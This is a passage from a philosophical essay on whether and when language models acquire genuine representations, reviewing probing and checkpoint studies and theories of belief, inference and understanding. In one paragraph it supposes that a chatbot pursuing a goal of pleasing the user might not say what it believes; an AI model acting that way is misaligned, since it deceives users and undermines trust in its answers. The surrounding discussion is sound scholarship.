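where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, and Δt is 0.2. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), where gravity accelerates it by 1 towards the sun at (0, 0). The formula puts it next at (0.9799, 0.1987), and its true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Someone using Kepler's approach would instead look back over many positions, notice that they lie on a circle, and continue the circle.

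The models appeared to use one approach or the other depending on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, probes accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the force. With two positions, the pattern reversed, and probes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force. The models given more positions also made better predictions, because a prediction based on a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than one calculated from two points.

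The original failure now looks more like the result of a reasonable choice of method than an inability to get beyond statistics. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they haven't shown that the models use either set of states. The force result is also less impressive than it sounds. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration as a fixed combination of three successive positions, so a model that sees two of them and accurately predicts the third already has nearly everything it needs to express the force. Liu and colleagues regard the ellipse models as curve-fitters that have missed the real mechanism, but in Wu's terms an ellipse can be the content of a representation as well as a force can.

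The Othello results in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* come closer to testing content against statistics. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and predicting only the next token doesn't require telling them apart. In the test that gave boards random labels, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing different boards when their legal moves differed, but 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. The states it drew on seem to be partly about which moves are legal and only partly about the board.

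They also ran a small test on three chatbots from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which had surely read about Newton's law. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The outcomes were forces, but the prompt didn't mention this. In the sample prompt, a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has an outcome of 0.00002908, and later, at (−26.04, −7.08), one of 0.00002909. Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 both times, as an inverse-square law requires. Most of the chatbots' answers were poor. The chatbots evidently had the law in some form but didn't apply it to this problem. This is weak evidence about those models, though, because the test used only five solar systems and gave no hint about what to look for. Newer models have since replaced them.

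### Answers that are not in the training text

Success on a test is stronger evidence if the answer wasn't available in the model's training text. Millière and Buckner describe the sophisticated sceptic as someone who thinks models only interpolate, meaning they handle cases similar to their training examples and fail on others. The best way to test this claim is to control what goes into the training text.

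Ahuja and colleagues (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner describe, did this for grammar. They trained models only on text in which each verb came right next to its subject, so "match the verb to the subject" and "match the verb to the nearest noun" gave the same results. After "The keys to the cabinet", the first rule gives "are" and the second gives "is". The models matched verbs to their subjects even when many words came between them, which never happened in the training text. A rule such as "match the first noun" would also get "The keys to the cabinet" right, so a full test has to include sentences like "Near the cabinets stands a key".

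Wu's principle predicts this outcome for a system with content-manipulable representations, though the content here is a fact about sentences. The outcome also fits the evidence from intervention experiments, which suggests that models use states that carry grammatical number.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also reports a result in the models' favour. The researchers tested transformers on new facts about Othello boards, such as whether black or white had more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, while an identical one without that training reached 75.4%. A list of moves doesn't include which side has more discs, so the first model had learned something about boards that helped it with a new task. The poor results with random labels still stand, but this result counts against the view that the model's knowledge was useful only for predicting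 moves.

Open problems in mathematics and newly invented games whose rules the player has to discover also have no answer to copy. Success at either would rule out the simplest form of retrieval but leave open how the model succeeded. A proof of an open problem may combine known methods in a new order, though mathematicians do this too, so it gives sceptics only limited support. Part of the proof may also already exist in an obscure journal. If software around the model keeps notes for it or checks thousands of attempts, some of the credit belongs to the software.

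### Whether text can teach causes

Wu also draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's book *Causality* (2009), which shows that statistics about what happens don't by themselves determine what causes what. Wu infers that training on the distribution of text can't, even in principle, produce states that track causes rather than mere correlations.

A barometer illustrates Pearl's point. Suppose there is a storm on 20% of days, and the needle is low on 90% of stormy days and 5% of the others. When the needle is low, the probability of a storm, P(storm | low), is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. If someone pushes the needle down, the probability of a storm, which Pearl writes as P(storm | do(low)), stays at 20%. Someone who had only watched the needle and the sky could not rule out the theory that low needles cause storms, because it fits the same observations.

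Pearl also showed how to calculate the effects of an action from observations alone if one already knows enough about how the variables are connected. His result therefore concerns observation without such assumptions. It doesn't transfer to language models as directly as Wu suggests, because text includes reports of what happened when people pushed the needle, as well as observations of needles and storms. For example, a medical journal might report that doctors gave a drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients, and that more of those patients recovered. To predict the end of such a report, a model has to track the results of interventions. It does so without carrying out the experiment, just as most people know that smoking causes cancer without having done the research themselves.

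*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that simple agents can learn a general strategy for experimenting by imitation alone. The agents were trained to imitate an expert who first experimented to find out what caused what and then used the result to reach a goal. They never chose an action during training, but when they could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in the training data. This is some evidence against the objection that a model can know only the causal facts somebody has written down. To use such a strategy, though, a model must be able to act, as a chatbot can when it runs code and reads the output.

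Arguing from the other direction, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions. The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time. We can ask the agent to choose whether to aim for at most k openings in 100 pushes or for more than k. As k increases, an agent that chooses well will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is near 70, so we can infer the probability it relies on from where it switches.

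If a language model were an agent of this kind, it would have causal knowledge regardless of how it had been trained. The theorem assumes a fully observable environment with a limited number of states, so it doesn't apply directly to a chatbot. It also implies nothing about agents that only look one step ahead. A "world model" in this sense is a set of probabilities that an observer can work out from the agent's behaviour, so a further argument would be needed to show that some state inside the agent has Wu's three marks.

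Even if Pearl's argument succeeded against language models, it would only limit what they can represent, without showing that they represent nothing. A person who thinks low barometer needles cause storms is wrong about the cause, but her thoughts are still about needles and storms.

### How much a failure or a success should count

The value of a test depends on how much more likely a result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we think a model is equally likely to have or lack content-manipulable representations of the things in a task. If it has them, it will fail the test 40% of the time; if it lacks them, it will fail 80% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that it has them from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. A success instead raises it from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

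The human results on believable conclusions show that systems with such representations often fail too, which narrows the gap between the two failure rates. If both rates were 80%, a failure would not be evidence either way. Similarly, when the training data contains the answers, systems without such representations can succeed, so a success is weaker evidence. Wu's principle is therefore most useful for a task that is easy for anyone who understands it and whose answer the training text makes unlikely. The altered riddle meets both conditions until people discuss it online and later models can learn the answer from those discussions.

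Failed tests cannot rule out genesis, because it requires only one content-manipulable representation, which could be of something as simple as grammatical number, and no list of failed tasks covers everything a model might represent. A single clear success could be enough to establish genesis if researchers then found the state responsible for it and showed that it had all three marks.

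## When in training representation would begin, and how to find out

If a language model has representations, it acquired them during training, because its initial random weights represented nothing. During training, engineers can save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights, as often as storage allows. Researchers can later load any checkpoint, train probes on its activations and intervene on those activations, just as they would with the finished model. They can also resume training from a checkpoint with different text.

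Checkpoints from a single run share an architecture, a vocabulary and an objective, so any difference between two of them comes from the training in between. Researchers outside the companies that train models depend on public checkpoints, such as those of the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM model families.

### Copying from earlier in a text

Suppose a story mentions Harriet Vane and, a page later, "Harriet" again. A model can predict "Vane" even if the name never appeared in its training data, by using the word that followed "Harriet" the first time. Two attention heads, which are units of the attention mechanism, can do this together. A head in an earlier layer tags each token with the token before it, so "Vane" gets the tag "follows Harriet". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token with that tag and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

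Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. According to Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as induction heads formed. The researchers measured how much lower the loss was late in a passage than near its start. The loss is −ln P, measured in nats, where P is the probability the model gives the right token. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means the right token went from at most 1.16 times as likely late in a passage as near its start to about 1.5 times as likely.

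The tagging heads formed before the induction heads. If nothing else used the tags at first, they were like the swimmer's pigment before a mutation connected it to the tail. Once training preserves the tags because they make copying possible, a teleosemanticist could say they represent which token came before. This would be a very modest kind of genesis, since the heads copy nonsense as readily as names and nothing in the process is about Harriet Vane.

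### From word endings to grammatical classes

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion weights each. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion. The model seems to have learned to handle irregular plurals, such as "women", by about 1 billion tokens, and sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb by about 4 billion. It had therefore learned agreement in the first 1.4% of the 286 billion tokens it was trained on up to the last checkpoint they studied.

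To see what had changed inside the model, they trained crosscoders, which are networks that break down the activations of several checkpoints into one shared list of features. This let them follow the same feature through training. For each feature, they estimated how far setting it to zero would shift each checkpoint from the right verb towards the wrong one, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect.

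| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Pythia apparently relied on particular word endings at first and on broader grammatical classes later. Prepositions help with subject-verb agreement because the "to" in "The keys to the cabinet" is a sign that "cabinet" isn't the subject. The model's feature for prepositions became important only after its accuracy had levelled off, so its internal workings kept changing while its behaviour stayed much the same.

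The percentages don't measure how large any effect was, and a feature with 99% of its effect at one checkpoint may have mattered little even there. Bayazit and colleagues also warn that their method of estimating effects does not strictly guarantee that those effects are causal. The earliest checkpoints are the hardest to interpret, and previous researchers found that a related method works poorly on completely random networks. If no clear features appear at the start of training, the method may be part of the reason.

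### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a model would track facts missing from its training text. They used a simple programming language with five instructions, which move a robot forward on an 8 × 8 grid, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up a marker. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turned the first grid of every pair into the second. The text never showed where the robot was partway through the program.

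A model with 350 million weights was trained on 500,000 random programs, or about 2.5 billion tokens. After training, it was given five new pairs of grids at a time and wrote a program that worked for all five 92.4% of the time.

For the first half of training, only about 10% of the model's programs worked, and at one point it answered every request with nine instructions to pick up a marker. Over the next quarter its programs became much more varied, but still only 25% worked. Nearly all the improvement came in the last quarter.

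Jin and Rinard trained probes about every 5% of training to identify the robot's direction, its position relative to its start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it, at each step of the program as the model wrote it. The probes did worst in the middle period, then improved along with the model's programs. By the end, the best probe's accuracy averaged 82.3% across the three facts.

This result counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a learner could use the tests found in code only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. The pairs of grids are such tests, and the model learned to use them by predicting tokens.

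Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model encodes what it "intends" to write next, but the evidence for this is thin. Their best probe predicted the robot's situation two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy, while guessing that the current situation would not change was right 75.6% of the time. For one instruction ahead, guessing was more accurate than the probe, at 83.9% to 79.2%. However, guessing had an advantage because it started from the robot's true situation, which the probe had to recover from the activations.

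### Separating the model from the probe

A probe can do fairly well even on an untrained network, as the Othello probes did, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the first checkpoint, before any training has occurred, and attribute any improvement at later checkpoints to training.

But training may have added only a cleaner record of the instructions. A powerful probe could then learn to work out the robot's position from that record, and the probe, rather than the model, would be doing the interpreting. Training the probe on random labels, a common control for what a probe can learn, wouldn't rule this out. Random labels are unrelated to the instructions, so even a perfect record of the instructions wouldn't help the probe predict the labels.

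Jin and Rinard instead changed what the instructions mean. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move, turn left". The robot ends up one square east with the true meanings, and one square west if "left" and "right" swap meanings. In a more drastic version, "turn right" means move, "move" means turn left and "turn left" means turn right, so the robot ends up one square north. The model and its activations stay the same, and a new probe has to learn where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the activations held only a record of the instructions, the new probe should do about as well as the original.

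| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings. The control also explains some oddly high scores early in training. When the model wrote the same program every time, any probe could learn where the robot would be, and do so equally well with left and right swapped.

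The result supports the view that the model encodes the robot's situation, but it isn't conclusive. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison, since it produces a mirror image of the original path, but it lowered the strongest probe's score by only 1.7 points. Changing all the meanings lowered it by 6.2 points, but also made the task harder, because four of the new instructions turn the robot, compared with two of the original five. The activations might also record the final grids in the prompt, which show where the robot ends up under the true meanings. However, the gap between the scores for the true and swapped meanings grew as the model's programs improved, as one would expect if the model was learning to track the robot.

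Jin and Rinard did not test whether the model uses this information, for instance by changing the robot's encoded position and checking whether the rest of the program changed to match.

### Why a sudden jump does not date genesis

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss fell smoothly, but several statistics of the words it produced changed abruptly around steps 230 to 250 of 600. The average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, as fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". This happened in all five runs. But Hong and Hong counted a word as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text, so the jump shows only that the network had learned to spell, and abrupt change is also common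 in systems that represent nothing, such as freezing water.

A jump can also come from how researchers measure progress. Hong and Hong describe an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that a score which counts only perfect answers can rise sharply while the underlying ability improves smoothly. Jin and Rinard's model is a possible example. If a working program needs eight correct instructions, and the model's errors are independent, then 25% of its programs will work when it gets 84% of the instructions right, and 90% will work when it gets 98.7% right. So the large improvement in the last quarter of training might reflect a much smaller improvement in accuracy per instruction. The choice of score can't explain every jump. Olsson and colleagues measured loss, which has no such threshold, and Kendiukhov cites other studies in which jumps persist on continuous measures.

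Genesis could also occur without a jump, since each of the three marks might develop gradually. Even if there is a jump, it may come late. In grokking, a small network memorises the answers to its training problems, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. The internal structure behind this success can build up gradually while accuracy on new problems stays flat, so a researcher who relied on accuracy alone would date the change too late.

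### A study designed for the question

None of these studies tested information, causal use and correctable error together, checkpoint by checkpoint. Here is how researchers could do it.

They would start with a simulated house, in which a program moves a hundred objects between rooms and boxes and writes reports of what happens. If Ann *leaves* a box in the attic, the box is now there. If she *misses* it in the attic, she only wishes it were. In the training text the lamp never leaves the cellar, though other objects end up all over the house. The test texts include some like this:

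*The lamp is in the box, and the box is in the cellar. In the attic, Ann leaves the box. In the kitchen, she misses it. The lamp is now in the …*

The correct answer, given the meaning of the text, is "attic". Choosing the room where the lamp usually appeared in the training text would give "cellar", and choosing the last room mentioned would give "kitchen".

The reports also contain a systematic mistake. Whenever someone moves the box that holds the clock, the writers forget about the clock and say it is still in its old room. But they report truthfully who comes across the clock later, so a model could predict those sentences better by tracking where the clock really is, even though the best prediction of what the writers say about its location is a false statement.

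At each checkpoint, starting with the untrained network, researchers would run three tests:

- *Information.* They train probes to find each object's room, then compare the results with those for the untrained network and for a version in which "leaves" and "misses" swap meanings. If the two verbs are equally common, the swapped version should be about as hard as the original.
- *Causal use.* They change the activations so that the box is in the garden instead of the attic. The model should now put the lamp in the garden as well, and leave a chair in the attic where it was.
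- *Correctable error.* When the model gives a wrong room, they check whether the probe finds the same wrong room and whether correcting the state corrects the answer. They also let the model read that Ann looked in the cellar and found no lamp, then look for an internal signal of the conflict and test whether the model needs that signal to change its answer.

The checkpoints would have to be close together early in training. If Pythia had one only every 5% of training, as in the robot study, the first after the start would have come about 14 billion tokens into its 286 billion, long after the model had learned agreement.

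Researchers would then give two copies of the last checkpoint different posttraining. They would reward one for correctly naming the rooms of objects other than the lamp and the clock, and the other only for short answers. Testing both again would separate the effects of rewarding truth from those of posttraining in general. Researchers would repeat the whole experiment from several random starting points, since a single run might be unusual.

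### What the rival views predict

| View | Lamp, before posttraining | Clock, before posttraining | Clock, after rewards for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has only statistical encodings | Cellar | Old room | Old room |
| Predicting text can produce states about the house | Attic | Says the old room but encodes the new one | New room |
| States about the house require a reward for truth | Attic or cellar | Old room | New room |

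The top row is the simplest version of Wu's suspicion. If the model put the lamp in the attic, and changing the box's location had the right effects on everything inside it, that suspicion would be hard to maintain for this model. If the model answered "cellar", it might still represent the rooms but fail to use those representations for the lamp. Running the causal test on objects that do move in the training text could reveal this.

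The other two rows are harder to tell apart. Someone who thinks, like Butlin or Williams, that a base model's task is only to produce likely words can accept that the model has a state that encodes the clock's true room. They would say that the state's function is to help predict who will come across the clock, and that it becomes about the clock only when training rewards true answers. If the same state explains the new answers after posttraining, both sides can say the result supports them.

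If representation begins suddenly, the three measures should rise at nearly the same checkpoint, while a gradual beginning would allow long gaps between them. A model can't use information that its states don't carry, so finding that information came first would not be evidence for gradual genesis, but a gap of billions of tokens between information and use would be. On the strong reading of misrepresentation, representation would not begin until the model used a signal that it had been wrong, which might never happen.

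On Hutto and Satne's view, content requires taking part in a community's practices, so none of these results would be enough for it. Automatic rewards for the right room don't amount to a community. Posttraining by human raters comes a little closer, but the model would have to take part in the practice of correction, not just be corrected.

### The same weights by chance

Suppose that a trained model passes every test, and that a random number generator with no connection to any training happens to produce exactly the same weights. This is possible, though for a model the size of Jin and Rinard's, with 16 bits per weight, the chance is 1 in 2 to the power of 5.6 billion.

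This is a version of the Swampman case that Landau and Keren discuss. The two models would respond identically to every test, but under classical teleosemantics only the trained one represents the lamp as being in the attic. An ordinary copy of the trained model, unlike the other model, inherits the training history because its weights result from that training.

Any real model has both its current workings and the history that produced them, so the study could not show which of the two matters for representation. The chance model separates them, but testing it wouldn't help, because both sides already agree on what the tests would show.

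Many people will find it absurd that two models could respond identically to every question and correction while only one of them represents anything. If they conclude that history doesn't matter, they need some other standard of error to show that a state means "attic" and not "attic or garden" (the disjunction problem). Bickhard would look for that standard in how a system maintains itself, but a language model does very little to maintain itself.

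Shea's view is less extreme than the classical one, since it allows Swampman to acquire content as he learns from feedback. But a chance model's weights are fixed in ordinary use, so feedback would have no lasting effect on them. Engineers could posttrain the model, but if its answers were already right, this would hardly change its weights. Shea would have to say either that the model still represented nothing, or that it began to represent when a training process left its weights as they were. The second answer may be defensible, because the process would have corrected the weights if they had been wrong, but it's a strange way for representation to begin.

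For a model trained in the usual way, the disagreement might make little difference to when representation begins. In evolution, a useful variant arises by chance and selection preserves it later, so a state can be useful for some time before it has a function. A training algorithm, by contrast, strengthens a connection because doing so lowers the loss on the current text. Almost from the beginning, then, a state's usefulness helps explain why it exists, and both sides could choose nearly the same checkpoint.

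### Content as the theorist's gloss

So far both sides have assumed that there is a fact about whether the model represents the lamp. The philosopher Frances Egan (2014) questions this. As Wu summarises her view, theorists attribute content to a system to explain it, and the system's states do not have content on their own. A cognitive theory describes which function a system computes, and talk of content is a gloss on that description that shows how the computation helps the system in its surroundings.

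If Egan is right, the study would reveal when it became useful to describe the model's states in terms of lamps and rooms, rather than when content entered the model. The description might be useful, for instance, because it let researchers predict what would happen if they moved the box. It could become useful at different times for different purposes, in which case there would be no single date of genesis, even with complete data. An engineer who only wants to predict the model's answers might find it useful at an early checkpoint, while someone who wants to explain the model's mistakes might not until a later one.

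Wu replies that the genesis problem remains, because something must make a system eligible for this kind of description. That is true, but the study would measure much of what makes a model eligible, including how its states covary with the rooms and how they affect its answers. These facts could hold even if the model did not yet have content.

Egan's view is harder to reconcile with Wu's third mark, which makes misrepresentation a failure for the system itself. If a state's content depends on a theorist's gloss, whether the state is false depends on that gloss too. Wu says the definition suits both realists and people like Egan, but Egan could accept the third mark only in a weaker form. She could say that whether a system gets what it needs is a fact about the system, and that calling its failure a false representation is our way of explaining it.

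A theorist's gloss is itself a representation. If the theorist's thoughts have content only because someone else interprets them, it is hard to see how the first interpretation could have come about. This is a serious problem for using Egan's view to explain how representation began in animals. It matters much less for a language model, because people who could interpret the model already existed when its training began.

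## Which capacities would be affected if genesis did not occur

We can often tell from the definition of a cognitive capacity whether it depends on representation, and so whether it would be affected if representation genesis never occurred in language models. In the same way, anyone who knows what a widow is can work out that a society without marriage would have no widows, even without knowing how marriage began. Wu asks which capacities would be affected, but is too pessimistic in saying that philosophers don't yet have the concepts to answer.

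A lack of representations could affect a capacity in two ways. The model might perform badly in predictable places, or certain descriptions of it might be false however well it performed. The first case is like a poorly forged banknote, which fails under an ultraviolet lamp. The second is like a perfect forgery, which passes every test that shops and banks have but isn't genuine because the central bank didn't issue it.

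Wu makes the claim about performance, and expects models to fail where the statistics of text and the structure of the subject diverge. The evidence for this is weak because people fail in some of the same cases, and each new generation of models may remove some of the failures. Better models would not weaken the claim about descriptions, but that claim raises the question of what our own representations contribute if a model that represents nothing could do everything we do. One reply is that they explain our success without being the only way to achieve it, just as wings explain how birds fly even though hot-air balloons fly without them.

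### Sorting the capacities

A proof is valid if each line follows from earlier lines by the rules, and a program can check this without information about who or what wrote it. A language model that writes valid proofs therefore has that capacity whether or not any of its states is about numbers. The same goes for winning at chess, writing code that passes its tests, and persuading a reader to change her vote. We can measure these capacities, and worry about them, without deciding whether genesis occurred.

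Other capacities are at risk because they are usually defined partly by what some state is about. Many capacities are defined this way because cognitive science, as Wu points out, describes mental states as representations and thinking as operations on them. Most also have a competing definition that doesn't refer to what a state is about.

| Capacity | A definition that requires content | A definition that does not |
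|---|---|---|
| Inference | Accepting a conclusion because of what the premises say | Deriving one sentence from others by a rule |
| Belief | Having an internal state that represents something as true | Behaving as if it were true |
| Knowledge | Having a true belief that isn't a lucky guess | Reliably giving the right answer |
| Understanding | Having concepts and connecting them | Handling new cases well |
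| Planning | Comparing possible futures | Choosing steps that lead to a goal |
| Lying | Saying what one believes to be false, in order to deceive | Sending false signals that pay off |
| Self-knowledge | Having true beliefs about one's own mind | Accurately predicting one's own performance |

We can't show that a capacity would be unaffected just by choosing the more convenient definition of it, because some of these definitions fit what people mean much better than others.

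### Inference and association

Suppose a man reads that the museum closes on Mondays, remembers that today is Monday, and concludes that the museum is closed. Paul Boghossian holds that the man has made an inference only if he takes his premises to support his conclusion. If "Monday" had merely made him think of "blues", that would be association. On this definition, a system without beliefs can't infer anything. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers consider the definition too demanding because it excludes reasoning that may occur unconsciously or in animals.

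Weaker definitions of inference allow that animals can infer, but they still exclude a system that represents nothing, because they define inference as a transition between representations. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum count a transition as inference if it follows a logical rule and the representations have a sentence-like structure, even if the thinker doesn't endorse the step. Buckner requires neither strict logic nor sentence-like structure, so an animal could infer something by using a mental map.

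A purely formal definition would remove the dependence. The rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" works for any subject, and we can state it using only the form of the sentences. Some evidence suggests that language models form general circuits of this sort. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Millière and Buckner, found one for syllogisms, but found that other parts of the model can override it when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

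Inference seems to require more than following a formal rule. From "if zibs vop then zibs glim" and "zibs vop", anyone can write down "zibs glim" without concluding anything about zibs. So if genesis did not occur, a language model could derive sentences as a proof system does, but it would be misleading to say that it had reached a conclusion.

### Belief without an inner sentence

Representationalists about belief, such as Fodor and Dretske, hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in the rest of one's thinking. On this view, a model without such states has no beliefs.

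Dispositionalists and interpretationists look at behaviour instead. For a dispositionalist, a woman believes that it's raining if she is disposed to act as if it were. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson say that she believes it if the belief is part of the best explanation of what she does. That explanation must also include a desire, since taking an umbrella shows that she thinks it's raining only if she wants to stay dry. The content of her belief belongs to the whole pattern of her behaviour, and no particular internal state has to carry it. A model could therefore have beliefs even if none of its internal states had Wu's three marks.

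Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a particularly strong view of this sort, which Millière and Buckner describe. People constantly say that chatbots answer questions, and they mean it literally. Cappelen and Dever argue that this everyday practice justifies us in believing that chatbots do answer questions, and that a system can't answer a question without the beliefs and intentions that make answering a sensible thing to do. But the argument is only as strong as the practice it relies on. People also say that a cash machine thinks they have no money, and few would defend that remark if pressed.

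### What Goldstein and Levinstein show

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein separate the question of whether language models represent the world from whether they have beliefs and desires. They take five conditions for representation from the leading theories and argue that language models meet all of them. A system's states must carry information about the world, help cause its behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection.

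Much of their evidence comes from work on the Othello model and on models' internal maps of places and colours. For ordinary reasoning, they also cite a 2023 study in which Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about household objects. In one, somebody ties a bundle of thick cloth to a long stick to wipe up a spill, and somebody else later uses it. Musker and Pavlick varied why the object was made, its structure and how the second person used it. Each change affected whether GPT-4 would call the object a mop, and structure and use mattered more than history, as they do for people. Musker and Pavlick themselves don't conclude that GPT-4 has an internal model of what makes something a mop, because they looked only at its answers.

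The evidence for different conditions comes from different systems, which weakens the overall argument. A state in a small transformer carries information about an Othello board and affects the model's moves, while GPT-3's answers suggest a structured grasp of colour. Establishing genesis would require showing that one state in one model has all three of Wu's marks. The board states are the best candidates, but most people mean more by "the world" than a game board.

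The argument from selection has a similar gap. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training, which keeps the weights that reduce the loss, to natural selection, which keeps useful traits. This comparison is a good reason to think that a model's states have functions, but it doesn't show that those functions concern anything beyond text, which Butlin and Williams doubt. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing physics would help a model predict a physics textbook, but a model might predict the textbook without representing physics, like the bookmaker who studies only past bets.

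### Why belief also needs stability

Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act as well as representations. A model can act in many ways by producing text. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that one version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals after it had played the responder, as if it had learned what the other side might want. More recent evidence comes from agents that write software, which break a large objective into steps, run tests, and change their approach when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the test failed and wants it to pass.

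Several things complicate this description. The user supplies the agent's goal, and the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one. Its behaviour comes from pretraining, posttraining and instructions, with no clear order of priority among them. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious problem. If a slight change of wording reverses a chatbot's answer, it's hard to say which answer it believes.

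Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that the one playing chess has no interest in a poem another wrote yesterday. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied answers, in which case the model doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply needs evidence from the model's internals, because any set of inconsistent answers would fit some combination of beliefs and lies. They find the evidence on belief and desire inconclusive.

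Researchers could look for that support using four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024. On their account, a belief-like state must track the truth, be logically coherent, be readable by the same method across topics, and guide what the model writes. Levinstein and Herrmann's own truth probes failed the coherence condition on negated statements.

A representationalist could therefore deny that a model has beliefs on the grounds that it represents nothing, or that its representations don't guide its behaviour in a stable way. Only the instability would matter to an interpretationist. Evidence that genesis occurred would answer only the first objection, which an interpretationist wouldn't raise.

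### Knowledge and understanding

Most philosophers hold that a person who knows something also believes it, so any view that denies beliefs to language models denies them knowledge as well. Grace Helton argues that to believe something, one must be able to give it up in response to strong evidence against it. This raises a further doubt about whether language models have beliefs, because a trained model's weights don't change when a user corrects it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still adjust its answers within the conversation, just as people can change their minds and later forget that they did. On this reply, the activations during a conversation count as beliefs, but what the weights store might not.

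An examiner who asks whether a student knows the date of a battle usually wants only the right answer. In that sense, a model that reliably gives correct answers has knowledge, whatever happens inside it. People can also learn from the model, just as they can learn the temperature from a thermometer, even though the thermometer has no knowledge.

Understanding is harder to sort because it covers so much. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz divide it into three tiers:

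- *Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is an example, since it responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects such features into facts. The model then produces "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" because of a link between its features for the man and the profession, and not merely because the words are a likely string.
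- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them.

Someone who denies that genesis occurred can accept the evidence for the first tier but reject its name. A post office sorting machine may connect two spellings of a city's name by sending letters marked "Munich" and "München" to the same bin, but it has no concept of a city. The second tier depends on Wu's third mark, because a link between two features counts as a fact about Michael Jordan only if it can be true or false.

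The highest tier depends least on content. Nanda and colleagues studied a case of grokking in which a small transformer learned to add as we do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It eventually found a general method that treats numbers as angles on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. This method replaces a table of all 144 such sums. Beckmann and Queloz note that grokking often comes with a fall in the network's internal complexity. The method would be simpler and more general than the table even if the angles represented nothing.

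In that case, the network would have found the rule for clock addition without understanding anything about numbers. Beckmann and Queloz may not object much to this conclusion. They claim only that the model's structures function analogously to human concepts, and they want to replace the yes-or-no question of whether models understand with research into how these "strange minds" work. They also stress that a model's understanding differs radically from ours because the model runs different mechanisms in parallel. The two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to be an example.

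### Planning and self-knowledge

Planning, in a demanding sense, means working through possible futures before acting and choosing among them. This requires states that stand for situations that don't exist yet and may never exist. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that the Othello model plays out sequences of moves in this way, but they cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found signs that a transformer trained on chess looks several moves ahead. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, features for a possible rhyming word become active before the model begins the line that will end with that word. If these features represent anything, they represent a word, and they help to produce that word rather than record it.

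Butlin's definition of agency is less demanding. A system is an agent if it can learn to select actions because they help it reach a goal over several steps. The system doesn't have to consider a future that doesn't happen. A chess program that only follows a huge book of stored replies might qualify if a learning process has improved the book game by game.

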